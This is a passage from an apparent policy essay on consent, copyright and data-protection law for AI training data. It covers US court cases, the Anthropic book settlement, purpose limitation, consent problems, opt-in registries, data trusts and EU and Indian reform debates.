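One argument is that the illustrator's interest in keeping her job is separate from her interest in how her drawings are used. Suppose every developer deleted her drawings and trained only on pictures by a million other artists, all of whom had agreed and received a fair price. If the publisher subscribed to that model and stopped hiring her, she would lose exactly as much as before, though nobody had used her data. The same could happen to an illustrator who never put a drawing online. Even a perfect right over her own drawings would not have saved her job. On this view, she needs what other displaced workers need, such as a union, severance pay or help with retraining. When Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023, limits on AI were among their main demands, and they pursued them as workers bargaining with employers.

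One reply is that this argument considers only one artist at a time. Illustrators, like factory workers, are easy to replace one by one but not all at once. If every illustrator could refuse, developers could not count on having a million others to train on. Illustrators would then have a collective interest in their data, which they could use to protect their jobs. Viljoen's relational account of data supports this, because it counts the effects on other people as part of what is at stake when anyone hands over data.

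This reply is weak in practice because a boycott would need nearly everyone to join, and about 18% of the artists in the Vermont survey would donate their work. Developers could also use pictures whose copyright has expired, or hire people to draw new ones. Nobody knows how many pictures a developer needs to make a model good enough for a publisher that needs images quickly. But if willing artists can supply enough, the others can't prevent the model from being made by refusing, though they may still be able to raise the price.

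Another reply is that contributing to one's own replacement is an indignity. If a company secretly records a receptionist's calls for a year to build the machine that takes her job, she has a complaint that a receptionist at another company doesn't have, even if both lose their jobs on the same day. Her complaint is about her data, but it would be almost as strong if the machine had failed and she had kept her job. It is therefore mostly the complaint about consent again, made worse by what the company meant to do.

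Losing work to a model therefore does not in itself mean that an artist was wronged by the use of their data, and leaving one artist's pictures out of training will not prevent the loss. Control over their data can still help artists protect their livelihoods by giving them bargaining power, as the right to strike does for workers seeking better wages. Many creators seem to distinguish the threat to their work from the use of their data. The 18 artists with the most common combination of views thought AI threatened art workers but were still willing to donate their pictures. Some of the writers Gero and colleagues interviewed worried more about their profession than about their own books.

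### What American courts have decided

Creators in the United States have mostly sued for copyright infringement, and developers have defended themselves with fair use. Judges decide whether a use is fair by weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, how much of the work the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market. Whether the author would have agreed to the use is not itself one of the factors.

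The best-known case is *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup found that training on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the settlement pays about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers had claimed 91% of them.

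The first payments, about 70% of each award, were scheduled for the week of 23 November 2026, according to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement. Lawyers for the class receive about $101.5 million, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. Two firms that the judge left out of those fees have appealed (Law360, *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*).

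Anthropic owed the money because of how it got the books, so the settlement doesn't establish that developers must pay for training data. Under Alsup's reasoning, Anthropic could have bought and scanned a second-hand copy of each book without paying the authors, who earn nothing from second-hand sales. An author who would have refused permission at any price could leave the settlement and sue separately, but by the same reasoning she could sue only over the pirated copy. The settlement also covers only books on an agreed list, so the nurse and the illustrator get nothing for a forum thread or a website of drawings.

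The $3,000 also doesn't measure what a book contributes to a model. If Anthropic had divided the same $1.5 billion by length across a training set as large as Llama 3's, a novel of 130,000 tokens would have earned $13. But books may be worth far more per word than the average web page, and Gero and colleagues cite experiments that rank them among the most valuable training data. Licence fees can also be much higher than $13, as in 2024, when the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 a book for permission to train on it for three years.

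Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* two days after Alsup's ruling. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) stresses that each decision depended on the facts before the judge, so neither settles whether other developers' training is fair use.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first appeals court to rule on AI training, and it sided with the copyright owner. It upheld a judgment against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search tool on material from Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that the court found 2,243 of Westlaw's headnotes (short summaries of points of law) original enough for copyright, and held that using them to train a competing service was not fair use.

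In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, Madigan (2026) expects the reasoning to extend to chatbots and image generators. That may be optimistic, because the court emphasized that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, and because the ruling doesn't bind courts in California, where authors and artists have brought many of their lawsuits. As of 5 November 2026, Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, still described the question of training on copyrighted work as unsettled.

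The Third Circuit's concern with competition is similar to the worry about being replaced, but it protects copyright owners, who may not be the people who wrote the work. Thomson Reuters owns the headnotes, and the editors it employed to write them have no claim. If Thomson Reuters trained its own model on the headnotes and dismissed the editors, copyright law would favor the company.

Google would go further than any of these rulings. PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* (2026) describes a policy paper from June 2026 in which the company argues that regulation should "address outputs, not inputs". Courts would then consider only whether a particular text or image copies an existing work. This is a reasonable way to deal with copied pictures, but it would let AI companies train on creators' work without consent, credit or payment. It wouldn't protect creators' jobs either,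 since a client could still use an AI-generated picture instead of hiring an illustrator, even if the picture copies nobody's work.

Lawmakers have done more than judges about disclosure, which artists in the Vermont survey support more widely than anything else. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers to publish information about their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. But the law requires only a summary, which an artist can't use to find out whether a model was trained on her pictures.

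### Paying back an unjust gain

Some legal scholars think copyright is the wrong tool. In *Unjust enrichment as a remedy for AI’s unauthorised use of protected data*, Li and Lee (2026) propose using unjust enrichment, an older legal doctrine. Under this doctrine, someone who receives a stranger's bank transfer by mistake has to return it even if she did nothing wrong, because the legal question is whether she may keep the gain.

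To use this rule against a developer, the illustrator would have to show that the developer gained something at her expense and that the gain was unjust. Li and Lee argue that developers gain by saving licence fees and building better models, while owners miss out on the fees. They rely mainly on the lack of consent to argue that the gain is unjust. The developer could then raise defences. Li and Lee see two advantages in this approach. The illustrator could recover the developer's gain without proving the size of her own loss, and the developer could pay without admitting that training is illegal.

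American courts have mostly dismissed unjust enrichment claims because, in their view, copyright law already determines what the owner can recover. The judge in Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage's case against Lovo similarly dismissed their unjust enrichment claim because New York's publicity statute already covered the matter. In 2024, David Millette tried to avoid this problem by suing OpenAI for unjust enrichment alone. English law is more permissive and allows such a claim alongside one for copyright infringement.

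The proposal doesn't fully avoid the dispute over whether training is lawful. Li and Lee accept that fair use could be a defence. If a court finds that training was fair use, the illustrator's claim probably fails, and if it finds the opposite, she can already sue for infringement. The claim would add most where copyright gives no protection, as with the facts about the private man in the four news items. But Li and Lee also say that a claimant must show protected ownership, and he doesn't own those facts.

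Courts would also have to calculate the developer's gain. They could use the licence fee it avoided, which might be thousands of dollars for a book, judging by the HarperCollins offer, or the book's share of the finished model, which may be closer to $13. The licence fee is easier to defend for books because they have a market. Nobody has ever sold a licence to a carers' forum thread like the nurse's, so a judge would have little evidence for setting a fee.

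Even a generous award would not suit everyone. Nearly 23% of the artists in the Vermont survey wanted no money for themselves and no profit for companies, and some of the writers cared most about who was collecting their work. If the developer paid these people, it would still be using their work in a way they had wanted to refuse.

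## A say in what the data is used for

The illustrator might gladly let a developer train on her drawings for a program that teaches children to read, but refuse at any price if the program makes posters for a party she despises. Her drawings are public, and neither program describes her falsely or degrades her. She wants a say in what her drawings are used for, and people can want that even for public data.

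Some professionals Kyi and colleagues interviewed felt the same. A product designer in France would be "pissed if someone used my work for political reasons", especially if a far-right group did it. An industrial designer mentioned the inventor of the Keurig coffee machine, who came to regret the waste it caused. A few interviewees did not even want credit for training a model, because they could not control what its users would make.

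### Purpose limitation

Purpose limitation is the closest thing in EU law to a say in what your data is used for. *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation*, by the Article 29 Working Party, the group of regulators that the EDPB later replaced, divides it into two duties. A company must specify its purpose by the time it collects the data, and must not later use the data in a way incompatible with that purpose. Purposes such as "future research" and "improving users' experience" are usually too vague to meet the first duty.

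A new purpose can still be compatible with the old one. To decide this, the regulators consider how closely the two are related, what people would reasonably expect given how the company got the data, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect people, and what safeguards the company has added. The GDPR now contains a similar list. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) explains that the GDPR also treats scientific research and statistics as compatible purposes if there are extra safeguards.

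Suppose a chatbot company decides to train on the hospital letter that the nurse pasted in. She shared it to get an answer to her question about a drug, which has little to do with improving a product for everyone. She expected an explanation, and the letter contains her brother's health data. Removing his name would strengthen the company's case for training on the letter, but probably not enough to justify it.

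The company could avoid the test by naming training as a purpose before she types anything. But the Working Party warns that a misleading notice does not make a use lawful, however carefully lawyers drafted it. Regulators should then work out the real purpose from the facts and from what people could reasonably expect.

The test helps much less with the forum thread from 2015. The UK's version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), as Parliament amended it in 2025, defines the original purpose as the one for which the controller collected the data. A developer that scrapes the forum collects the thread for training from the start, so its purpose never changes. The nurse wrote the thread to help other carers, but her purpose doesn't count under this definition. The amendment is stricter about data collected by consent, which a company must usually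 ask again to use for something new, even scientific research.

### Why "training a model" names no final use

The French data-protection authority, CNIL, gives an example in which purpose limitation works well. An organisation photographs trains carrying passengers and uses the pictures to train a program that measures crowding. Passengers can find out what the program is for and decide whether they mind.

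*Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) explains that medical data used to stay close to its purpose because models needed labelled examples. Recordings of seizures, for instance, went into models about seizures. Developers can now adapt a general-purpose model to uses that nobody could have known about when the data was collected. The thread about the brother's seizures may help a chatbot write sales emails. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that training collections are larger than any single purpose requires.

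CNIL requires developers of general-purpose systems to name the type of system and the capabilities they can reasonably foresee. "Development of a generative AI model" is too vague, but naming a large language model that can answer questions, translate, summarise and classify text is specific enough. A checklist from CNIL (2026) repeats this rule. CNIL also recommends, as good practice, that developers name the riskiest capabilities and any functions the design rules out.

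Developers can comply with this by listing a model's capabilities, but the list doesn't show how the model will be used. A model that summarises text can summarise case notes for a social worker or intercepted messages for a secret police force. The nurse might accept one use and refuse the other, but she couldn't tell from CNIL's approved wording which to expect. The EDPB's scraping guidelines allow a similarly general description when developers rely on legitimate interests. According to Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web*, a developer that hasn't decided on a model's end use should state the objective of the development, for example whether it is commercial or scientific.

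*Zweckbindung revisited*, a history of purpose limitation, argues that the principle was a deliberate response to computers, which can process data for any purpose. On that account, the principle was meant for technologies like general-purpose models, so these models strengthen the case for limits rather than making the principle out of date. Someone still has to decide what the limits should be.

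### Three problems for consent

Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) argue in *Can AI be Consentful?* that even people who are asked directly and agree to training cannot meaningfully agree to everything a generative model may do with their data. They call the difficulties the scope problem, the temporality problem and the autonomy trap.

People who agree to AI training on their data can't foresee how the model will be used. In Pistilli and Trevelin's example, a voice actor lets a company use his recordings for audiobooks, but the resulting model could also use his voice to give financial advice, endorse a politician or deliver hate speech.

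People can validly agree to things they can't list, though. Someone who gives a piano to a school doesn't need to know every tune the pupils will play, only how much she is permitting. The voice actor permitted only audiobooks, so a political advert in his voice breaks the agreement, and he has a fair chance of hearing about it. The illustrator can also exclude political posters when she licenses her drawings, and may recognise her style if someone breaks the terms. The problem is worst for the nurse, because nobody asked her. Even if a developer had promised to respect her wishes, she could hardly tell from a chatbot's answers whether the developer had done so.

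Consent to AI training has lasting effects, whereas a patient's consent to an operation covers one event. The trained model stays in use, and its parameters keep the influence of the data. Developers build new versions on it, and other models may learn from its outputs. People's reasons for agreeing also change. One software engineer told Kyi and colleagues that he was fairly comfortable with AI tools being trained on his code while they were weak, but would be much more reluctant if they could threaten his job prospects.

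The voice actor can withdraw fairly effectively if his clone is a separate model, because the company can delete it. Recordings people have already downloaded will remain. The illustrator can grant a licence for three years and have her drawings left out of later models, but the existing model keeps what it has learned from them. The nurse has no licence to end, and her brother may mind the thread more when he next applies for a job than he did in 2015. People can't withdraw a newspaper interview after it is printed either, but newspapers don't normally keep making new products from old interviews.

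**The autonomy trap.** Consent is supposed to give people control over their own lives, but people who consent to training may help build systems that later restrict them. Pistilli and Trevelin mention lending models, which learn from people's financial histories and may then limit their access to credit, and synthetic voices that say things the original speaker rejects.

The voice actor could easily fall into this trap, since a clone he approved may take the jobs he would have chosen, and the illustrator could lose commissions in the same way. But many sensible agreements, such as mortgages, also restrict people later. They become traps mainly when people couldn't foresee the restriction or can't get out of it, so this problem largely repeats the other two. In the nurse's case, a hiring model trained on other carers' threads could work against her brother whatever she had agreed to, so her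 consent isn't the cause.

Pistilli and Trevelin suggest an alternative, which they take from the researcher Catherine Flick. Consent would waive expectations that developers otherwise have to respect. This suits the voice actor well, because nobody may clone his voice by default and he waives that protection only for audiobooks. It doesn't yet suit the nurse, because people haven't agreed on what developers must not do with a forum thread.

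### The argument from taking part

Even if consent can be made to work, contributors need a reason why their wishes about a model's uses should count. The most promising one is that training involves them in those uses:

1. People have good reason not to take part in something they believe is seriously wrong, even in a small role.
2. People whose data trains a model take part in what others do with it.
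3. Nobody should make people take part in something they have good reason to avoid without letting them refuse.

If this is right, contributors should be able to refuse uses such as weapons and surveillance. Clearview AI, for example, collected billions of photos from social media and other sites without telling the people in them, and used the photos to build a face-recognition tool that police forces and governments use. Someone who has campaigned against such tools may have helped to build one by posting photos online.

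The premise about taking part is the doubtful one. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for a shared wrong when they intentionally participate in it, however little difference they make. The nurse didn't intend to take part in any wrong, so it would be unfair to blame her if an arms manufacturer used a chatbot trained on her posts. But a conscript who opposes a war isn't to blame for starting it either, and he still has a complaint against the people who conscripted him. The argument therefore works better as a complaint about being made to contribute than as a worry about guilt. Guilt becomes a real worry when people are asked for permission. If the illustrator licenses her drawings to a company she knows will use them for propaganda, she shares some responsibility for the propaganda.

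The argument doesn't support a right to refuse a rival product. An illustrator who won't help train her own competitor is protecting her income, and she may have no moral objection to the product. She can reasonably complain that it is unfair to make her equip a competitor. But that complaint is about competition, and a fair price might settle it, whereas no price would settle an objection to weapons.

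### Three objections

Authors have never controlled what readers do with what they learn. A chemist who writes a textbook can't stop engineers at an arms company from reading it. That power would be dangerous, because a politician could forbid critics to use his speeches, and a drug company could keep its trial reports from researchers looking for side effects. The law already overrides some authors' wishes. For example, Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, mention that Americans may use music in religious services without infringing copyright.

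This is a good reason to keep the claim narrow. Readers decide what to do with their knowledge and are responsible for what they do, while a developer copies the textbook to make a product. Authors already control some uses of copies. Many Creative Commons licences, which let anyone share a work on stated terms, forbid commercial use without restricting how readers may think about or use the ideas. A say in training could work similarly, as long as it doesn't block criticism or research in the public interest.

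Developers can also point out that one person's data makes no detectable difference to a large model, but a tiny contribution can still be part of what a group does. The philosopher Jonathan Glover answered this kind of argument in 1975 with a story about 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat 100 beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No bandit noticeably harms any villager, but together they leave the villagers with no lunch.

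But the size of a contribution surely affects the strength of the claim. The nurse's thread is a tiny part of a general model's training data, so her objection to one of the model's uses can't weigh much against the interests of everyone else. A few hundred patients whose recordings make up the whole training set of a medical model have a much stronger claim.

The most practical objection to giving everyone a veto is that no usable model would remain. Suppose a million people contribute to a model, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of objecting to a particular use, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is 0.99999 to the power of one million, or about 1 in 22,000, so almost every use would be forbidden, including harmless ones.

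This rules out a veto over the whole model, but contributors could have a right to withdraw only their own data from models meant for that use. In the same example, about ten of the million contributors would withdraw, and the developer would hardly notice. However, the developer might need to train a separate model for each disputed use. Developers could afford this for a small model but not for a leading commercial one, unless they grouped uses into a few broad categories, such as civilian and military.

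### Limiting the purposes of trained models

In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) propose attaching the purpose to the model itself. They imagine a university hospital that trains a model to detect depression from speech, using recordings and medical records that psychiatric patients volunteered. An insurer then obtains the model and applies it to people who phone its hotline. In another version, the insurer obtains the anonymised recordings and trains its own model. They also describe a company using the hospital's model to evaluate job interviews.

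If the recordings and the model are truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't restrict either transfer. It applies again when the insurer assesses a particular caller, but people who need insurance may feel they have to agree to the assessment. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also find the existing compatibility test weak, because companies apply it themselves and can skip it if they get consent.

They propose that developers may train, use and pass on a model only for the purposes the training data was collected for. Anyone who trains on an existing dataset must be able to show what those purposes were and keep to them, even if the data is now anonymous. Before training, developers would also have to assess how others might misuse the model. If they found high-risk uses, they would have to register the model with an authority, which could stop them from publishing it and require hosted access instead.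 Under hosted access, the model stays on the developer's computers and outsiders send requests to it, so the developer can refuse those from an insurer.

These rules protect the callers as well as the patients, which individual consent can't do. They also give the patients a good reason to trust the hospital. But the rules are hard to apply to a chatbot. Carers, reporters and illustrators put their material online for thousands of different purposes, and hardly any of these people were thinking of AI training. If developers had to respect each purpose strictly, they couldn't train a general model on the web. The rules would forbid very little, though, if "helping people with text" counted as a shared purpose. They therefore suit specialised models much better, especially those that depend on volunteers.

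### Licences that exclude uses

Contributors could also set limits by contract. *Towards Standardization of Data Licenses* (2019) proposes the Montreal Data License, which separates rights over the data from rights over the trained model and its outputs. Under a research licence, for example, a company may reuse the trained model and its outputs only for research, and may not give others access to the model. Other terms let it sell the outputs or the model itself. The illustrator could use such a licence to allow research but refuse commercial image generators, and add a clause against political advertising.

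A licence binds only people who need it. If a court decides that training is fair use, a developer can ignore the illustrator's terms and train on the drawings. The nurse's brother has no copyright in the thread, so he has nothing to license. A dataset of works under thousands of different licences also brings back the veto problem, since a model trained on all of it would have to obey every exclusion.

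Developers sometimes state limits on use themselves. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) describes model documentation that lists unsuitable uses, such as safety-critical systems. Such a list helps careful users, but it doesn't stop anyone who has downloaded the model from ignoring it, and the developer may have written it without asking any contributors.

### Checking permission when someone uses the model

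Hutiri and colleagues, who work at Sony AI, propose checking permission each time someone asks a model for something. Their system assumes that everyone has refused until they opt in. The company's interest is easy to see, since Sony also owns one of the largest music companies, but the proposal deserves attention because it lets people permit some uses and refuse others. Their example is a request for a version of Adele's song "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the musician Grimes:

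1. A program called the User Intent Agent reads the request and picks out the song and the voice.
2. It passes both to an Opt-in Agent, which looks them up in a Consent Registry, a database where rights holders enter their conditions.
3. The registry has no entry for the song, which counts as a refusal. Grimes has an entry that allows people to combine her voice with their own original material.
4. The Opt-in Agent compares the request with her conditions and rejects it, because the user wants to combine her voice with somebody else's song.
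5. The User Intent Agent tells the user why and suggests a request that would pass, such as using her voice for a song the user has written.
6. If a request passes, the system generates the song, records the use and credits Grimes, who can then be paid.

The conditions come from a pilot project between Grimes and two music companies, CreateSafe and TuneCore. Rights holders could change or withdraw their permission at any time, or grant it for a limited period. They could also see how often the Opt-in Agent had made queries about them. For recognisable voices, this addresses much of the problem of scope and temporality. The voice actor could allow audiobooks, refuse adverts and change his mind next year.

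The check works only if developers build it into their products, consult the registry honestly and keep users from getting around it. Like a block on artists' names, it does nothing about models that people run at home. Hutiri and colleagues accept that the registry needs the industry's support, and that it is still unclear who should own it and how accurate the checks can be. Users could also lie about what they plan to do with a song. A law could require large companies to run the check, but it would be hard to enforce against hobbyists.

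The system also works only when a request refers to a particular person, so it misses requests that just describe the illustrator's style. Hutiri and colleagues concede that nobody can give permission for a whole genre, and that famous artists may gain most because users ask for them most. The nurse gains nothing, because nobody will ask a chatbot to imitate her forum posts.

More importantly, checking requests doesn't address the argument from taking part. An officer who asks a model to pick targets from a list doesn't name an artist or carer, so the Opt-in Agent has nobody to look up, even though the people in the training data have contributed. Requiring permission at the output stage can protect a persona, and to some extent a style, but it can't give contributors a say in whether an army uses the model.

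### Who should decide?

People know their own objections best, but they often have little power to refuse. A software engineer told Kyi and colleagues that his company could do what it wanted with its employees' code, so "we can't really tell them they can't use our code for training". Customers can be in a similar position. In 2019, Germany's competition authority ruled that Facebook had abused its dominant position by requiring its users to let it collect their data from other services and websites. Users who disliked the terms had no comparable network to move to.

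Unions can bargain where individual workers can't. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, has made agreements with two AI voice companies, Replica Studios and Narrativ. Performers can opt in or out and have some say in how the companies use their voices, though Pistilli and Trevelin think it is still unclear how far this protects them. A union also needs someone to bargain with, as voice actors have in studios and voice companies. The nurse wrote her posts in her spare time, and no developer needs her to write another. Very few of the professionals in Kyi and colleagues' study belonged to a union.

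A data trust could represent people who have no common employer. The legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence proposed in 2019 that people pool their rights over data and choose trustees with a legal duty to act in their interest. Different trusts would offer different terms, so one could permit only medical research and another could permit almost anything for a fee. The carers on the nurse's forum might well form a trust, which would respond to developers on their behalf and bargain over thousands of threads at once. The trustees would also need rules for people whom members write about but who aren't on the forum themselves, such as the nurse's brother. One rule could be to remove a thread if its subject objects.

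Some material belongs to a community more than to any of its members. Hutiri and colleagues point out that many folk songs have no traceable individual creator, and that the communities that cherish them may not regard them as anyone's private property. In that case, a single singer would be the wrong person to ask for permission. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has recorded hundreds of hours of spoken Māori and used them to build speech-recognition tools. It shares the data only with organisations that agree to respect Māori values and pass the benefits back to Māori people.

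That arrangement works partly because Te Hiku Media holds the recordings and has an established relationship with the speakers. The members of an online forum or the readers of a newspaper rarely have a body that could speak for them. A community's decision can also override the wishes of some members, for instance if elders refuse a use that younger speakers want. Viljoen's relational account favours collective decisions, but it doesn't settle who counts as a member or how to treat those who disagree.

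Who should decide therefore depends on the use. People should decide for themselves about anything that reproduces their voice or face, and unions can help them get decent terms. Communities have a better claim than individuals to decide about songs and languages they hold in common. But withholding data rarely prevents models from being used for weapons or mass surveillance. If the nurse and everyone on her forum withdrew their posts, an army could still buy a model trained on other people's words, and the people it targeted would be no safer. Contributors who object to such uses need a right to withdraw, but they also need legislators to decide which uses of a model to ban for everyone, whoever supplied the data.

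## Consent and opt-out rules in practice

A right to opt out helps people only if they know about it, can use it without much trouble, and can rely on developers to honor it. In the EU, developers may generally train on public posts and copyrighted works until someone objects. The right to object belongs to the person the data is about under data-protection law, and to the owner of the work under copyright law.

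### The legitimate-interests test

Under the GDPR, a developer that doesn't want to ask for consent usually relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis. The EDPB's scraping guidelines (consultation version, July 2026) list three conditions for this. The developer must pursue a legitimate interest, it must need the personal data for that purpose, and the interests and rights of the people whose data it uses must not override that interest.

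Suppose a developer applies the test to the carers' forum. Building a chatbot is a lawful aim, so the developer easily meets the first condition. Necessity is harder to show, because the EDPB wants developers to consider artificial data first, set precise criteria for what they collect, and filter out what they don't need. The developer can argue that a chatbot has to learn how carers actually write, but this doesn't explain why the developer needs usernames or one man's employment history.

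In the balancing test, the developer can count its own precautions in its favour. The EDPB's list includes excluding certain sources by default, collecting only freely accessible pages, making it easy for people to use their rights, and limiting memorisation. The nurse's thread was on an open page, which helps the developer. Her brother's illness and his not knowing about the scraping count against the developer.

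The guidelines also protect accuracy a little. They recommend scraping reliable sources, recording dates and checking the data before training. A date would at least show that the brother lost his bakery job in or before 2015.

The main weakness is that the developer does the weighing itself. Outsiders rarely see the result unless a regulator or court asks for it.

### The right to object

People may object when a company relies on legitimate interests, but they need grounds relating to their own situation, as Lokke Moerel, a law professor at Tilburg University, explains in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The company can still refuse if it shows compelling legitimate grounds. The brother might say that he is applying for jobs and fears a model could reveal his diagnosis. The nurse's dislike of commercial chatbots would be a weaker ground.

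Moerel says that the EDPB and the French regulator CNIL want developers to go further and keep a list where people can name websites they don't want scraped for data about them. People wouldn't have to give reasons, but they would still have to find out which developers exist and contact each one.

In 2025, a German court considered how much such objections count. Meta planned to train its AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts from 27 May, and a consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop it. The court refused on 23 May. It found that Meta had a legitimate interest and no less intrusive way to pursue it that would be equally effective. In balancing that interest against those of the people affected, the court gave weight to the posts already being public, Meta's plan to remove direct identifiers such as names and addresses, and users' ability to object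 or make their posts private.

This was an urgent proceeding, so the court examined the law only provisionally. Its reasoning also depends on an opt-out that works best for users who noticed it. Meta warned that it might still process information about people who had objected if others posted about them or shared their picture. If the nurse had written her thread publicly on Facebook, her posts about her brother could still have gone into the training data even if he had objected.

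### Health data and private messages

The GDPR is stricter about "special categories" of data, which include health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. A developer needs both a legal ground and a specific exception to use them. One exception covers data that people have clearly made public themselves, but it doesn't apply to the brother's diagnosis, which he never published.

Crawlers inevitably collect some health data by accident. The EDPB thinks an earlier EU ruling about search engines, *GC and Others*, may help a developer in this position. The developer must take measures to avoid collecting such data and to stop it from spreading, and the EDPB wants each case assessed individually. A crawl of news sites that happens to include a politician's illness might be acceptable, but a forum for carers is about illness, so collecting health data from it is hardly accidental.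 The EDPB suggests excluding websites that by their nature contain certain types of data, which would protect the brother without requiring him to do anything.

Regulators can also prevent training by negotiating with companies. On 4 December, Ireland's Data Protection Commission published its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), about agents that people connect to their email or messaging accounts. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their agents and similar tools extracted. The regulator told them this was a serious intrusion and would break the GDPR, and the companies committed not to do it.

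That commitment matters most for the people a user corresponds with. If the nurse connected an agent to her email, it could read years of messages from her brother. A ban on the training protects him in a way that an opt-out for users can't.

The regulator was less categorical about health data and the other special categories. It said companies may train on such data only if they fully comply with the GDPR. It had secured commitments from several companies but was still negotiating. It also reminded people to look for opt-out settings, so users still have to do much of the work of protecting their ordinary data.

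### The reform that EU governments backed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. A new provision, Article 88c, would state that developing and running AI can be a legitimate interest. dig.watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* explains that developers would still have to pass the necessity and balancing tests, and that people would get an unconditional right to object.

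National governments changed their positions on this provision several times. In March 2026, Latvia complained that singling out one technology threatened the GDPR's neutrality, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026). A draft from 15 April rejected the article outright, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Denmark then objected that little simplification was left, according to the Council's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026).

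By September the article was back as Article 88bis in a leaked draft from Ireland, which was chairing the talks. Teachers' unions protested in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that the draft had dropped the Commission's exclusion for children and its protections on data minimisation, transparency and the right to object. Stroebele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) reports that the next version restored a right to object after several countries pressed for it.

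EU governments agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the agreed text lets companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. The balancing test still applies because it is part of that legal ground. Safeguards and the ordinary right to object apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal ground.

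The text allows special-category data, such as health data, in a training set only if it is there incidentally. A company that finds such data must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties. Scraping the carers' forum would probably still be prohibited, because anyone scraping it would expect to collect health data.

noyb is scathing about the deal. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it a "digital expropriation" and argues that the text would make processing automatically lawful whenever it happens "in the context of AI", even for people who have never been customers of an AI company. It adds that the safeguards are empty, because the same duties apply to any processing already.

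"Automatically" is too strong if the balancing test survives, as Cornelißen says it does. The safeguards also add a little. For example, they would extend the right to object to AI uses that rest on a contract. But noyb is right that developers relying on legitimate interests would take on hardly any new duties. *The Digital Omnibus*, from the digital-rights network EDRi, makes the criticism more carefully, warning that the provision could create a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable. A judge who reads in the statute that AI training can be a legitimate interest may apply the rest of the test less critically.

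The governments also weakened the Commission's best safeguard, an unconditional right to refuse. Under the ordinary right, the nurse has to give reasons, and the company may override them.

White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the definition of personal data stays as it is. But under a new article in the package, data with the names replaced by codes isn't personal for a recipient who can't identify anyone. A developer that buys such data might therefore not have to apply the GDPR to it. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) summarises a paper by the legal scholar Douwe Korff, who welcomed the withdrawal of the Commission's new definition but warned that attempts to revive it continue.

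None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Germany's vote is little evidence of its view on AI training, because it had pushed harder than anyone for looser data rules and disliked other parts of the text. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and three-way talks with the governments and the Commission can start only then. Marina Kaljurand, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, says she won't compromise on data protection, while the other, Aura Salla, wants real deregulation. They also have more than 1,500 amendments to work through.

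Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals surveyed in Irish finance opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent, even though their employers might benefit.

### India's closed list

India's data-protection act of 2023 has no legitimate-interests test. A company needs consent unless its purpose is on a fixed list, and it can't add to that list by arguing that its product is useful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* locates the list in section 7 of the act. The list includes state benefits, court orders, medical emergencies, disasters and employment, as well as the use of data that people hand over voluntarily for a stated purpose.

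That is much stricter than EU law for the brother, since a developer would apparently need his consent to use what his sister wrote about him. But the act doesn't apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, so the developer could use everything the nurse posted about her own life, and she couldn't even object. The developer would have to separate her sentences about herself from her sentences about him, and many are about both.

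The private man has more protection than the nurse because a newspaper published the items about him. A developer would struggle to find him and ask for his consent, so it would have to leave the items out or break the law. The main duties don't begin until May 2027 under the government's November 2025 timetable, so nobody knows yet how strictly India will enforce them.

### Copyright opt-outs in the EU and the UK

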